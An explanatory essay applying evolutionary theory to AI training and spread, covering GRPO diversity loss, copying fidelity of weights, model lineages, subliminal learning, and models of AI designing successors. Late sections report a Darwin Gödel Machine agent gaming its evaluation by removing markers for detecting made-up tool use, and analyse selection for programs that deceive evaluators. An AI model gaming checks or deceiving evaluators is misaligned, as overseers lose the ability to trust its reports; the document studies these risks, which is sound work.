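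The extra factor in plain GRPO reduces diversity among correct methods. Suppose two correct methods have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and the checker gives both full marks. Under the replicator equation they have equal fitness, so both become more likely as wrong answers become less likely, and their ratio stays at three to one. Under plain GRPO, the score of the more common method rises three times as fast, so the ratio grows. Rad and colleagues conclude that whichever correct method starts out most probable eventually takes over. Plain GRPO can still be written as a replicator equation, but only if a method's fitness includes its current probability.

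Chance can eliminate methods too. The model samples only a few answers per question, so the number that use a given method fluctuates, which Rad and colleagues liken to genetic drift in a small population. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that GRPO ends up with a single answer with probability 1 if the steps are small enough and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The theorem applies to the limit of endless training, so it can't be used to predict how much diversity an actual training run will lose.

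*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small controlled test with three equally correct answers. GRPO concentrated on one of them, and did so faster when the starting probabilities were more unequal. Once the other two had become too rare to be sampled, they received almost no updates and could not recover. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high, so accuracy on a single attempt didn't suffer. The loss of diversity matters when a model gets many attempts at a hard problem, because a model that always uses the same method tends to fail in the same way each time. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) links this loss to a fall in Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds.

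*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) found in larger experiments that single-attempt accuracy can also collapse. After a long period of improvement, it dropped abruptly in Qwen and Phi models under five standard versions of the training. The researchers then gave the models four different methods for each training question and added a term that holds back any method growing faster than the others. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% after GRPO and 56.7% after the new training. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 22.3% and 33.3%, respectively. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B scored 32.6 percentage points higher with the new training than with the standard methods.

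AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 13-point gain amounts to about four problems, but Huang and colleagues found gains on every benchmark they tried. Qwen3-4B stayed at 43.3% when it was given the four methods without the balancing term, which suggests that the gain came from preserving the methods. In evolutionary terms, the balancing term makes a method less fit as it outgrows its rivals, much as Hawks do worse when they become common.

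Their explanation for the collapse in accuracy is less certain than their finding that diversity fell. They argue that training concentrates probability on one strategy, while answering varied questions accurately requires several. They acknowledge that this need not happen on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, because its questions share the same four possible answers.

Two other methods of training on a single reward, PPO and Expert Iteration, cause the same loss of diversity as GRPO, according to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026). How much diversity is lost depends on the learning rule. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly, reduces the loss.

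### Selection without new variation

On one view, gradient descent selects among the variation present at the start of training and never replenishes it. The replicator equation gives this view some support. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) shows that if each type $x$ has a fixed rating $r(x)$, its share at time $t$ is proportional to its initial share times $e^{ct\,r(x)}$, where $c$ is a constant. In this case, selection only reweights the initial population. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen methods a language model already has but cannot reliably take it beyond them.

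The view is too strong for real networks. Softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but in practice some answers are too rare to be sampled. Training can change which answers are too rare, because learning to solve one problem changes the weights that the model uses for others, and the next batch of answers comes from the changed model. A method that would have appeared once in a million attempts at the start may become common enough to reward later.

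The view that training is a form of selection also fits a model's answers better than its weights. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes how a network starts with small random weights and gradient descent repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the error. The final values may not have been anywhere in the network at the start, so training calculates new weights as well as favouring some old ones.

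Developers can also add a counterpart to mutation, commonly by rewarding the policy for its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability across possible answers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* links this technique to the replicator–mutator equation. The entropy bonus keeps some probability on rare answers, but it does not by itself make them useful.

### From the equation to evolution

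Even if training follows the replicator equation, that does not show that AI systems are already evolving, because a process can fit the algebra of selection without being natural selection. The wage gaps in Frank's example are one such case, and changes in belief are another. According to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), the shares in the equation can stand for the make-up of a population, the mix of strategies in play, or one agent's beliefs. A scientist can become more confident in a hypothesis without the hypothesis reproducing.

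In the reinforcement learning described above, the shares belong to ways of answering a question. There is one model, and each training step replaces its weights with slightly different ones. No version of the model competes with another or leaves more copies, so Lewontin's conditions do not hold for models. The process is closer to an animal learning from experience. Erden and Faltings draw a long parallel between machine learning and evolutionary theory, but they say gradient descent is not population-based and warn against matching populations and genotypes one-to-one with parts of it.

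The answers a model produces during training could be treated as the population. Huang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, the answers differed, and successful ones led to more answers like them in later batches. Loosely, this is variation, differential fitness and heredity, with the weights carrying the resemblance. That reading is defensible, but it describes the evolution of problem-solving methods inside a model, so it gives no reason to expect models that are good at spreading to become more common.

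The developer also decides what counts as success. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while deliberately adding errors to the checker's results. As long as the checker passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones, accuracy improved, though more slowly with more errors. When it passed incorrect programs more often, accuracy fell. Training favours whatever the checker accepts, which can include behaviour the developer did not want. It does not favour a behaviour for making the model more likely to be copied, unless the reward depends on that.

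Some training involves selection among whole models. In population-based training, developers train many versions of a model in parallel and replace the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. This meets Lewontin's conditions because the versions differ, the copies resemble their originals, and better versions leave more copies. However, the developer makes the copies and chooses the test that determines which versions are better.

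## What is copied when AI systems spread, and how faithfully?

When an AI system spreads, people and programs may copy its weights, an altered version of them, or the text that instructs an agent. A new model can also pick up behaviour from an older model's output, and developers copy each other's methods. Some copies are exact, while others only loosely resemble the original. Accuracy matters because selection can build on an improvement only if later copies keep it.

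### Weights files

A company that serves a model to many users loads the same weights file onto many machines, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. Ordinary software copies the weights, and the model does not have to take part.

Qwen1.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 72 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up 144 gigabytes, or about 1.15 trillion bits. The expected number of errors in a copy is the number of bits times the error rate per bit.

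In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich write that DNA copying initially produces about one error per 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair bring the final rate in animals, plants and fungi to one in 10 billion or lower. At the initial rate, a copy of the Qwen file would contain about 11.5 million wrong bits, and at the final rate of one in 10 billion, about 115.

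The error rate of computers varies with the equipment, electrical noise and cosmic rays. If it were one error per $10^{15}$ bits, about one copy of the file in 900 would contain an error. Software can catch almost all of these errors by computing a short code, called a hash, from the original file and again from the copy. If the two codes differ, the software fetches the file again. With a 256-bit hash, a randomly damaged copy has about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of passing. Such checks might help preserve an AI system's goals for very long periods.

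### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how much information selection can maintain. Suppose the fittest sequence has $L$ symbols, and each symbol has a small probability $u$ of coming out wrong. The whole sequence then comes out right with probability $Q = (1-u)^L \approx e^{-uL}$. Suppose also that this sequence makes $\sigma$ copies for every copy that any other sequence makes, and ignore the tiny chance that a faulty sequence mutates back. If $x$ is the share of the fittest sequence, the replicator–mutator equation becomes

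$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(\sigma Q - \bar f), \qquad \bar f = 1 + (\sigma - 1)\,x.$$

The share stops changing when $\sigma Q = \bar f$, which gives $x = (\sigma Q - 1)/(\sigma - 1)$. This is positive only if $\sigma Q > 1$. Taking logarithms gives $uL < \ln\sigma$, so the maximum length is

$$L_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}.$$

In a longer sequence, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and the fittest sequence disappears despite its advantage.

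| Error rate per symbol | Maximum length if $\sigma = 1.1$ | Maximum length if $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10 | 230 |
| 1 in 100,000 (DNA before repair) | 9,500 | 230,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion (DNA after repair) | 950 million | 23 billion |

The threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life, because the first replicators probably copied themselves too inaccurately to maintain a sequence as long as even the simplest genome. Saakian, Biebricher and Hu (2011), in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox*, argue that the limit is much looser if some mutations are fatal and badly damaged copies cannot reproduce. Harmless errors also loosen the limit. A formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* implies that if a fraction $\lambda$ of errors do not affect fitness, the maximum length is roughly $\ln\sigma/[u(1-\lambda)]$.

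At the error rate of repaired DNA and with $\sigma = 1.1$, the basic formula gives a maximum length less than a thousandth that of the Qwen file. The real limit would be higher, since many single-bit errors would barely affect the model. Hash checks make $u$ practically zero, which removes the limit. Eigen's threshold is therefore no obstacle to the evolution of weights files, but it could matter where copying is less exact.

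### Fine-tuned and merged models

A developer who fine-tunes an open model starts with an exact copy of its weights and then changes them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and reconstructed family trees from the links between derivatives and their parents. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own. Some other lineages on the site were nearly 40 generations deep.

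Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as the task, licence and languages that each developer had listed, and their model cards, which are documents describing the models. They did not compare the models' weights. For their main measure, they counted the terms in each model's metadata, made rare terms count for more, and calculated how closely two models' terms matched on a scale from 0 to 1.

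Fine-tuned models from the same family were much more alike than models paired at random, so in this respect they show heredity in Lewontin's later sense. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were usually more similar to each other than to the parent. Random copying errors would make them less similar to each other than to the parent, because two sets of errors separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its child.

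To see what could explain this, suppose a trait has two possible forms and each child switches from its parent's form to the other with probability $m$, independently of its siblings. A parent and child then match with probability $1-m$, and two siblings match with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$. If $m$ is 20%, parent and child match 80% of the time and siblings 68%. If $m$ is 70%, parent and child match 30% of the time and siblings 58%. Siblings match more often than parent and child only if $m$ is above 50%, so that most children make the same switch. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations on Hugging Face are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. Some of the effect may be due to record-keeping, however, because a fine-tune's metadata usually includes a tag naming its parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks.

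The direction was clear for individual traits:

- The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, and usually changed from a restrictive or commercial licence to a more permissive one, sometimes against the terms of the parent's licence.
- The task differed in 23% of cases.
- Models that supported many languages tended to have descendants that listed only English.
- A child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards that described themselves as automatically generated.

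Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to pressures from the market and developers' habits. In the Price equation, a consistent difference between parents and their children belongs to the transmission term, and it would change the population even if every model had the same number of derivatives. The figures show how developers alter the models they copy, but not that English-only or permissively licensed models leave more descendants, as selection would require.

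Metadata is also an imperfect guide to heredity. A developer can change a licence without changing the weights, or change a model's behaviour without updating its description. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so a fine-tuned model probably resembles its parent more closely in its weights than in its metadata.

A developer can also merge two or more parent models by combining their weights. Laufer and colleagues compare this to sexual reproduction, but merged models are much rarer than other derivatives, and the researchers left them out of their analysis of family resemblance.

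### Agent instructions and memories

An agent's instructions and stored memories are usually text, so a user or a program can copy them exactly into another agent. The new agent may still behave differently if it runs on a different model.

Copying is less exact when a model rewrites the text, for example to shorten a long memory. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has a 5% chance of losing or garbling any given instruction. About half of the instructions would survive 14 rewrites. If the complete set spread twice as fast as any damaged version, selection could maintain at most 13 instructions under Eigen's formula. More frequent errors would lower this limit. An agent can avoid the problem by keeping the original file and copying that instead.

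### Behaviour passed on through training data

Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. The student can acquire much of the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of its weights. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can even acquire a trait that seems absent from the training data. They called this subliminal learning.

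*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that isn't purely numbers in the right format. A student model trains on the remaining answers and then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models. Their theory and experiments suggested that the teacher and student might have to start from the same weights. With the same starting weights, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers would also pull the student's other behaviour towards the teacher's.

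Nief and colleagues found that the transmission was fragile. They mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after, but only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used during training. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

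In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, so it is not purely a product of LoRA. They also found it between different models. Most of their experiments used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

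| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The transfer does not require shared ancestry, but shared ancestry makes it far stronger when the student is trained only on numbers. In other experiments, the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and teachers related to the student were not consistently better at passing it on.

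Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. A filter that looks for mentions of animals cannot detect this kind of signal.

The traits in these experiments were simple preferences for animals, trees and colours. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. Subliminal learning shows that a student can inherit a trait nobody meant to pass on, but not that it inherits the teacher's behaviour as a whole nearly as faithfully as copying a file would.

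### Design knowledge

Developers also copy ways of building models by reading each other's papers, reusing published code and hiring each other's staff. Code and data sets can be copied exactly, but people may interpret an idea from a paper differently and so implement it differently. Much of a new model's design can therefore come from an older model, even if its training starts from random weights instead of the older model's weights.

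### Can copying be too exact?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that competition between replicators is not enough to produce complex adaptations. He used the Price equation to argue that differences in a trait must also correlate with differences in reproduction, over many generations of faithful inheritance. New individuals must also keep replacing a large part of the population. He thought corporations would fail these conditions because they copy too loosely, and that molecular machines could be made to fail them by copying too exactly.

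Yudkowsky's example of exact copying was a tiny machine that builds copies of itself from encrypted instructions. If one wrong bit scrambles all the instructions, a faulty copy does not work and leaves no descendants. Some faults in assembly might still pass from machine to machine, but he expected them to make little difference to reproduction, such as cutting the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The covariance between the trait and reproduction would then be close to zero, so selection would have almost no effect.

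Copying a hash-checked weights file adds no variation. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection for the same reason. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, writes that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", and he added it by randomly changing the coefficients of a group of models. When conditions changed, the best model came from the altered group about 80% of the time, though the test used only simple statistical models and artificial data.

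Exact copying prevents accidental variation but still allows deliberate variation. Developers on Hugging Face change models on purpose, and others can copy each changed version exactly. This combination suits selection well because copying errors don't degrade useful changes. AI systems that design their successors could become another source of variation. A hash doesn't prevent deliberate changes, since a person or program that alters a file can compute a new hash for it.

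Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised another objection. One described a population of self-copying machines with a circuit that eventually stops the copying. If a mutation disables the circuit in one machine, that machine's descendants can multiply without limit. This result takes only one step of selection, so it doesn't matter that the machines never evolve anything complex.

Another reader argued that encryption would put the machines at a competitive disadvantage, because they would constantly have to decrypt their instructions and could not adapt to new conditions. That objection is weaker for weights files, since checking a hash takes very little computation compared with running a large model.

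### Does redesign leave enough resemblance?

Yudkowsky argued that corporations have weak heredity. A company may create a spin-off, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be divided between the two. If each spin-off keeps half of what makes its parent unusual, only a sixteenth is left after four generations. Selection can't accumulate improvements over hundreds of generations if its effects fade so quickly. Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence produces most of the complexity in corporations, and that bankruptcy adds only a little selection.

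Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems may change through wholesale replacement and large leaps, whereas evolution typically proceeds by small modifications. If a company trains its next model from new random weights, the old lineage of weights ends.

One reader replied to Yudkowsky that he had chosen the wrong unit. The economist Eric Beinhocker argues in *The Origin of Wealth* that selection acts on business plans, not on corporations. Another reader doubted that business plans are copied faithfully enough, because people's ideas are vague and differ from mind to mind. AI developers can exactly copy methods that exist as code or data, but they face the same problem with methods that depend on the judgement of experienced staff.

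The objection therefore applies strongly to treating a company's successive flagship models as one lineage of weights, but less to families of fine-tuned models, where each generation starts from its parent's weights. Even the deepest of those families have few generations by biological standards. For a type to grow from 1% to half of a population in 40 generations, its fitness must be about 12% higher than that of its competitors. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage took 768 generations to spread. Selection over so few generations can favour large improvements that developers introduce, but it has little time to accumulate small ones.

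### Traits that pass between lineages

In the standard picture of evolution, organisms inherit their traits from their parents, and lineages form a branching tree. AI developers also take traits from unrelated models, by copying a technique, merging weights or training on another model's output. Tang and colleagues point to two other studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection applies less well as lineages mix in this way.

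A technique can spread much further than the lineage of models that first used it. Suppose one lineage has 1% of the population and a new technique that gives it a fitness of 1.1, while its competitors have a fitness of 1.0. After ten generations its share is about 2.6%. If every competitor then copies the technique, the whole population has it, but the lineage stays at 2.6% because it no longer has a fitness advantage.

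Sharing has stopped selection between the lineages in this example, but the technique has spread far more widely than the lineage that introduced it. The technique is the better candidate for a replicator, as a gene can be when it moves between species of bacteria. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that such transfers are common in bacteria, which still evolve by natural selection. Where developers share freely, selection may therefore act more on techniques, data sets and pieces of code than on whole models. A technique can also spread because developers find it useful, even if it makes no model more likely to be copied.

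## What happens to selection when AI systems design their successors?

Selection still operates when AI systems design their successors, but it explains less of the improvement, and it favours systems that design good successors as well as those that perform well themselves. People have done most of the designing so far, but two mathematical models from 2026 describe what could change if AI systems did it instead.

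### Designed variation and random mutation

A mutation in DNA is usually small and has no tendency to be useful, and a later mutation can reverse it. An AI system that rewrites software can change most of it at once, in a chosen direction, and is unlikely to return to an earlier version by accident. Harris calculates that about $7 \times 10^{2408239965311}$ programs would fit in one terabyte of memory. Nearly all of them would crash or loop forever. Random changes mostly produce such programs, as Ray feared when he designed Tierra, but a competent designer avoids them.

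Good design can raise fitness without selection. If every program in a population has a fitness of 1 and designs a successor with a fitness of 1.1, mean fitness rises by 10%, entirely through the transmission term of the Price equation.

Even in biology, the fittest type does not always win, because its offspring may be much less fit than it is. Harris illustrates this with a fitness peak, where fitness is highest for one combination of traits and falls off around it. For two traits, a population centred on the peak grows in the long run by the factor

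$$f_{\max}\cdot\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}$$

per generation, where $f_{\max}$ is the fitness at the top and $\nu$ is the square of the typical mutation size divided by the width of the peak. If the top has a fitness of 2 but the peak is only as wide as a typical mutation, $\nu$ is 1 and the factor is 0.76. If the top has a fitness of 1 and the peak is ten times as wide, the factor is 0.90, so the lower peak wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and virus experiments have supported it.

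### Harris's tree of programs

Harris represents AI development as an infinite tree in which each point is a program and its branches lead to the successors it might design. Branches never rejoin, so no line of programs returns to an earlier design. "Design" here means that a computer runs program $m$ and outputs program $n$ with probability $Q_{nm}$, without implying any intention.

People can't set these probabilities, which follow from the program and the computer. But people own the computers, so they decide how much computing to give each program's successors, and Harris treats that amount as the program's fitness $f_m$. They could base it on results in a well-defined task or on their own judgement. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then

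$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t).$$

This is the replicator–mutator equation for discrete generations, written in amounts rather than population shares. Here, though, the list of types is infinite, and each program has its own way of producing successors.

A program's long-term success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the size of program $n$'s lineage $s$ generations after it starts with one unit. The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation in the long run:

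$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

Suppose two programs, A and B, start with equal shares. Program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generations | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 99.4% |

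A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. Someone who compared the two programs only on their own performance would have bet on A.

The exponent averages fitness in two ways. Within a generation, it uses the ordinary mean, so a lineage in which half the programs have a fitness of 4 and half have 0 grows by a factor of 2. Across generations, the factors multiply, so a lineage that alternates between 4 and 1 also grows by an average factor of 2 per generation, rather than the ordinary mean of 2.5. If every program in a generation has a fitness of 0, the lineage ends, however good its later designs would have been. B survives in the example only because people gave its successors some computing power in the first generation. If they had given it only to the best performer, B's lineage would have died out immediately.

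A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes everything the descendant produces. If all the exponents exist, only branches with the same exponent as the original program can hold a lasting share of the population.

Harris gives an example in which a program with a fitness of 1 has two equally likely successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. In each later generation, fitness rises or falls by half as much as in the one before. A lineage that always rises approaches 2, but one that falls at the first step can never exceed 1. Any lineage with a downward step eventually loses its share of the population, because later improvements can't make up for it.

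### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

Mean fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model. If each program can design only one successor, which has half its parent's fitness, fitness falls towards zero because there are never two programs for selection to act on. Harris admits that this seems counter-intuitive, since a capable program should be unlikely to design a worse one, but notes that a temporary decline might be necessary for later success. Something similar happened in Avida, where one population evolved the EQU function only after a mutation that cut fitness by more than half.

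One way to prevent a lasting decline is to give every program at least some fixed probability $\eta$ of producing a successor as fit as itself. Harris calls this η-preservation. It guarantees that the long-run growth factor is at least $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the highest fitness that any line of programs can reach or approach. This guarantee is weak, since the floor is only 0.1 when $\eta = 0.05$ and $f^* = 2$, and mean fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

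A stricter condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least a probability $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. Harris proves that if this condition holds and $f^*$ is finite, mean fitness converges to $f^*$, and almost the whole population ends up with a fitness close to it.

Programs that are not locked lose at least 5% of their successors to locked copies in each generation, so the unlocked part of the population can grow by a factor of at most 1.9 from its own reproduction. A locked copy with a fitness of 1.95 loses none and grows by a factor of 1.95, so it outgrows the unlocked programs and every locked copy with a lower fitness. The same argument works for a fitness of 1.99 or any other value below 2. Eventually, nearly all running programs are locked copies, which no longer redesign anything.

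Developers could approximate η-locking by storing an exact copy of every model and continuing to run some of the copies. Guaranteeing that an old copy keeps its fitness would be harder, because the copy may become less useful as tasks and competitors change. Harris avoids this problem by giving every program a fixed fitness.

The theorem also requires fitness to have an upper limit. Suppose each new program is far fitter than all its predecessors together, and 5% of its successors are locked copies, 1% are the next improvement and 94% do not work. Mean fitness then grows without limit, but in each generation close to 94% of the programs do not work. Harris has not been able to prove whether mean fitness under η-locking can keep returning to low levels when fitness has no upper limit.

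A program can have high fitness without being useful to people. Harris proves that if fitness converges and a program's expected usefulness is a continuous, bounded function of its fitness, then the population's expected usefulness converges to the value corresponding to the highest fitness, which could be low. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, the usefulness of a typical program may not matter much, even when almost all programs are close to maximum fitness.

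### Selection for deceiving evaluators

A program may get more computing power than it deserves by exploiting the mistakes of the people who evaluate it. Harris models this by splitting fitness into two parts, $f = f_C + f_D$, where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deceiving the evaluators. Programs inherit the two parts independently, so a deceptive program is no better or worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

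Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a program's fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable, honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable program that deceives the evaluators has 13. The odds of the deceptive type grow by a factor of 1.3 per generation, so it goes from 1% to half of the population in about 18 generations. This can happen without anyone wanting deceptive programs, as long as the evaluators reward them by mistake.

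The result depends on deception raising a program's fitness. If evaluators catch most attempts and withdraw the computing, deception lowers fitness, and honest programs have the highest $f_D$. The same theorem then predicts selection for honesty. The independence assumption also matters, because a more capable program might be better at deceiving people, which would make deception harder for evaluators to catch as development went on.

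Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated, objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, but programs could still evolve to exploit faults in the tests. Harris calls the suggestion provisional because the model is so simple. It leaves out communication, alliances and strategic competition between AI systems, and its programs can't adjust their designs to what other programs or people do. It also leaves out merged models and shared code, which developers already use, and chance, which can wipe out a promising lineage while it is small.

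### Growth regret

Harris's theorems describe where evolution ends up, but not how long it takes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution after a change in the environment. Its model builds on one that Lo developed with Thomas Brennan.

In each generation, every individual chooses action a or b. The same action succeeds for everyone, a with probability $p$ and b otherwise. Individuals who chose the successful action leave $m$ offspring each, and the others leave none. A lineage's behaviour, $f$, is the fraction of its members who choose a, so the lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ when a succeeds and $m(1-f)$ when b does.

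If a succeeds 90% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 90% of its members choose a. If they all chose a, the lineage would die out the first time b succeeded. Growth factors multiply over time, so the long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of the factor. This is highest when $f = p$, where $f$ is the fraction of members choosing a and $p$ is the probability that a succeeds.

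Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its growth regret:

$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The same quantity measures how much growth a gambler loses by betting according to the wrong probabilities. With $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$, the regret is

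$$0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.37$$

per generation. If successful individuals leave two offspring each, the lineage with $f = 0.5$ always stays the same size, since half of its members double and the other half leave nothing. A lineage with $f = 0.9$ typically grows by a factor of $e^{0.37}$, or about 1.45, per generation. After ten generations it is typically about 40 times as large.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation

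Lo and Zhao suppose that $p$ changes permanently from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$. A small lineage already has the new best behaviour, and everyone else still has the old one. In their main numerical example, $p$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 is already adapted.

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and the adapted lineage gradually takes over. Lamarckian evolution is named after the naturalist who thought organisms pass on what they acquire during life. Under it, the other lineage also learns, closing a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one in each generation. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and the best behaviour is 0.6, its behaviour goes from 0.4 to 0.42 and then to 0.438.

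Agent-directed evolution adds a search step before learning. An agent creates $n$ variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of $\rho$. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. With one variant and $\rho = 0.5$, the search closes a quarter of the gap on average. This moves behaviour from 0.4 to 0.45, and learning then moves it to 0.465.

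Let $\Delta$ be the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment, and let $G_n(\rho)$ be the average contribution of search. Lo and Zhao derive the long-run rate at which the population's regret falls and simulate how many generations it takes to reach 1% of its initial value.

| Kind of evolution | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | $2\Delta$ | 0.16 | 145 |
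| Lamarckian | $-2\ln(1-\lambda)$ | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | $-2\ln(1-\lambda)+2G_n(\rho)$ | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The ranking holds whenever $\lambda > 1-e^{-\Delta}$. In the example, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1%, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reach the 1% mark and is slower than Darwinian evolution. A larger change in the environment makes the condition harder to meet because it strengthens natural selection. If $p$ changed from 0.5 to 0.9, learning would have to close more than 31% of the gap per generation. Lo and Zhao prove the ranking for long-run rates and for the time to reach a sufficiently strict target, but not for every target.

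Most of the Darwinian delay in the example comes from the rarity of the adapted lineage, which takes roughly 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. Because the model has no mutation, Darwinian evolution can't produce adaptation if no lineage is adapted at the start. Learning and search don't require an adapted lineage to begin with.

Creating more variants helps less and less. Five variants reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty reduce it only to about 3.7. With $\rho = 0.5$, adding variants can multiply the contribution of search by at most about 2.3. Even with $\rho = 1$, when a variant can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, going from one variant to 10,000 multiplies that contribution by just under ten. If creating variants uses resources, an agent that tries to save resources therefore creates only a few. When each variant uses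 a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the best number in the example is five. The best number is zero for problems where each variant can make hardly any progress.

The ranking is less surprising than it looks because Lo and Zhao assume that all learning and every variant move behaviour in the right direction, so adding a search step can only help. In practice, changes to an AI system often make it worse. Lo and Zhao also measure speed in generations, but a generation takes longer if an agent has to test its variants one after another. Their results show how a reliable ability to improve behaviour would speed up adaptation, but they don't show that AI systems have that ability.

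### Adapting to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. Search and learning move the agent's behaviour towards $\tilde p$, although $p_{\text{new}}$ is still best in the real environment. The agent approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and its scores keep improving. Creating more variants speeds this up. They cite a case in which an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up tool use.

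Natural selection eventually corrects the population in this model, because reproduction still depends on real results and the small adapted lineage has kept the right behaviour. But correction can be slow, particularly when the evaluator's target is close to the best behaviour. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.5. An agent at the evaluator's target loses about 0.02 in growth per generation, and an adapted lineage that starts at one in 10,000 takes about 460 generations to reach half of the population. With a target of 0.55, it takes about 1,800.

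Harris's result about deception shows when this correction would fail. In Harris's model, people allocate the computing power, so a mistaken evaluation determines which programs reproduce. Selection then strengthens the error. Real outcomes can correct a bad evaluator only if they affect which systems spread and some better system has survived.

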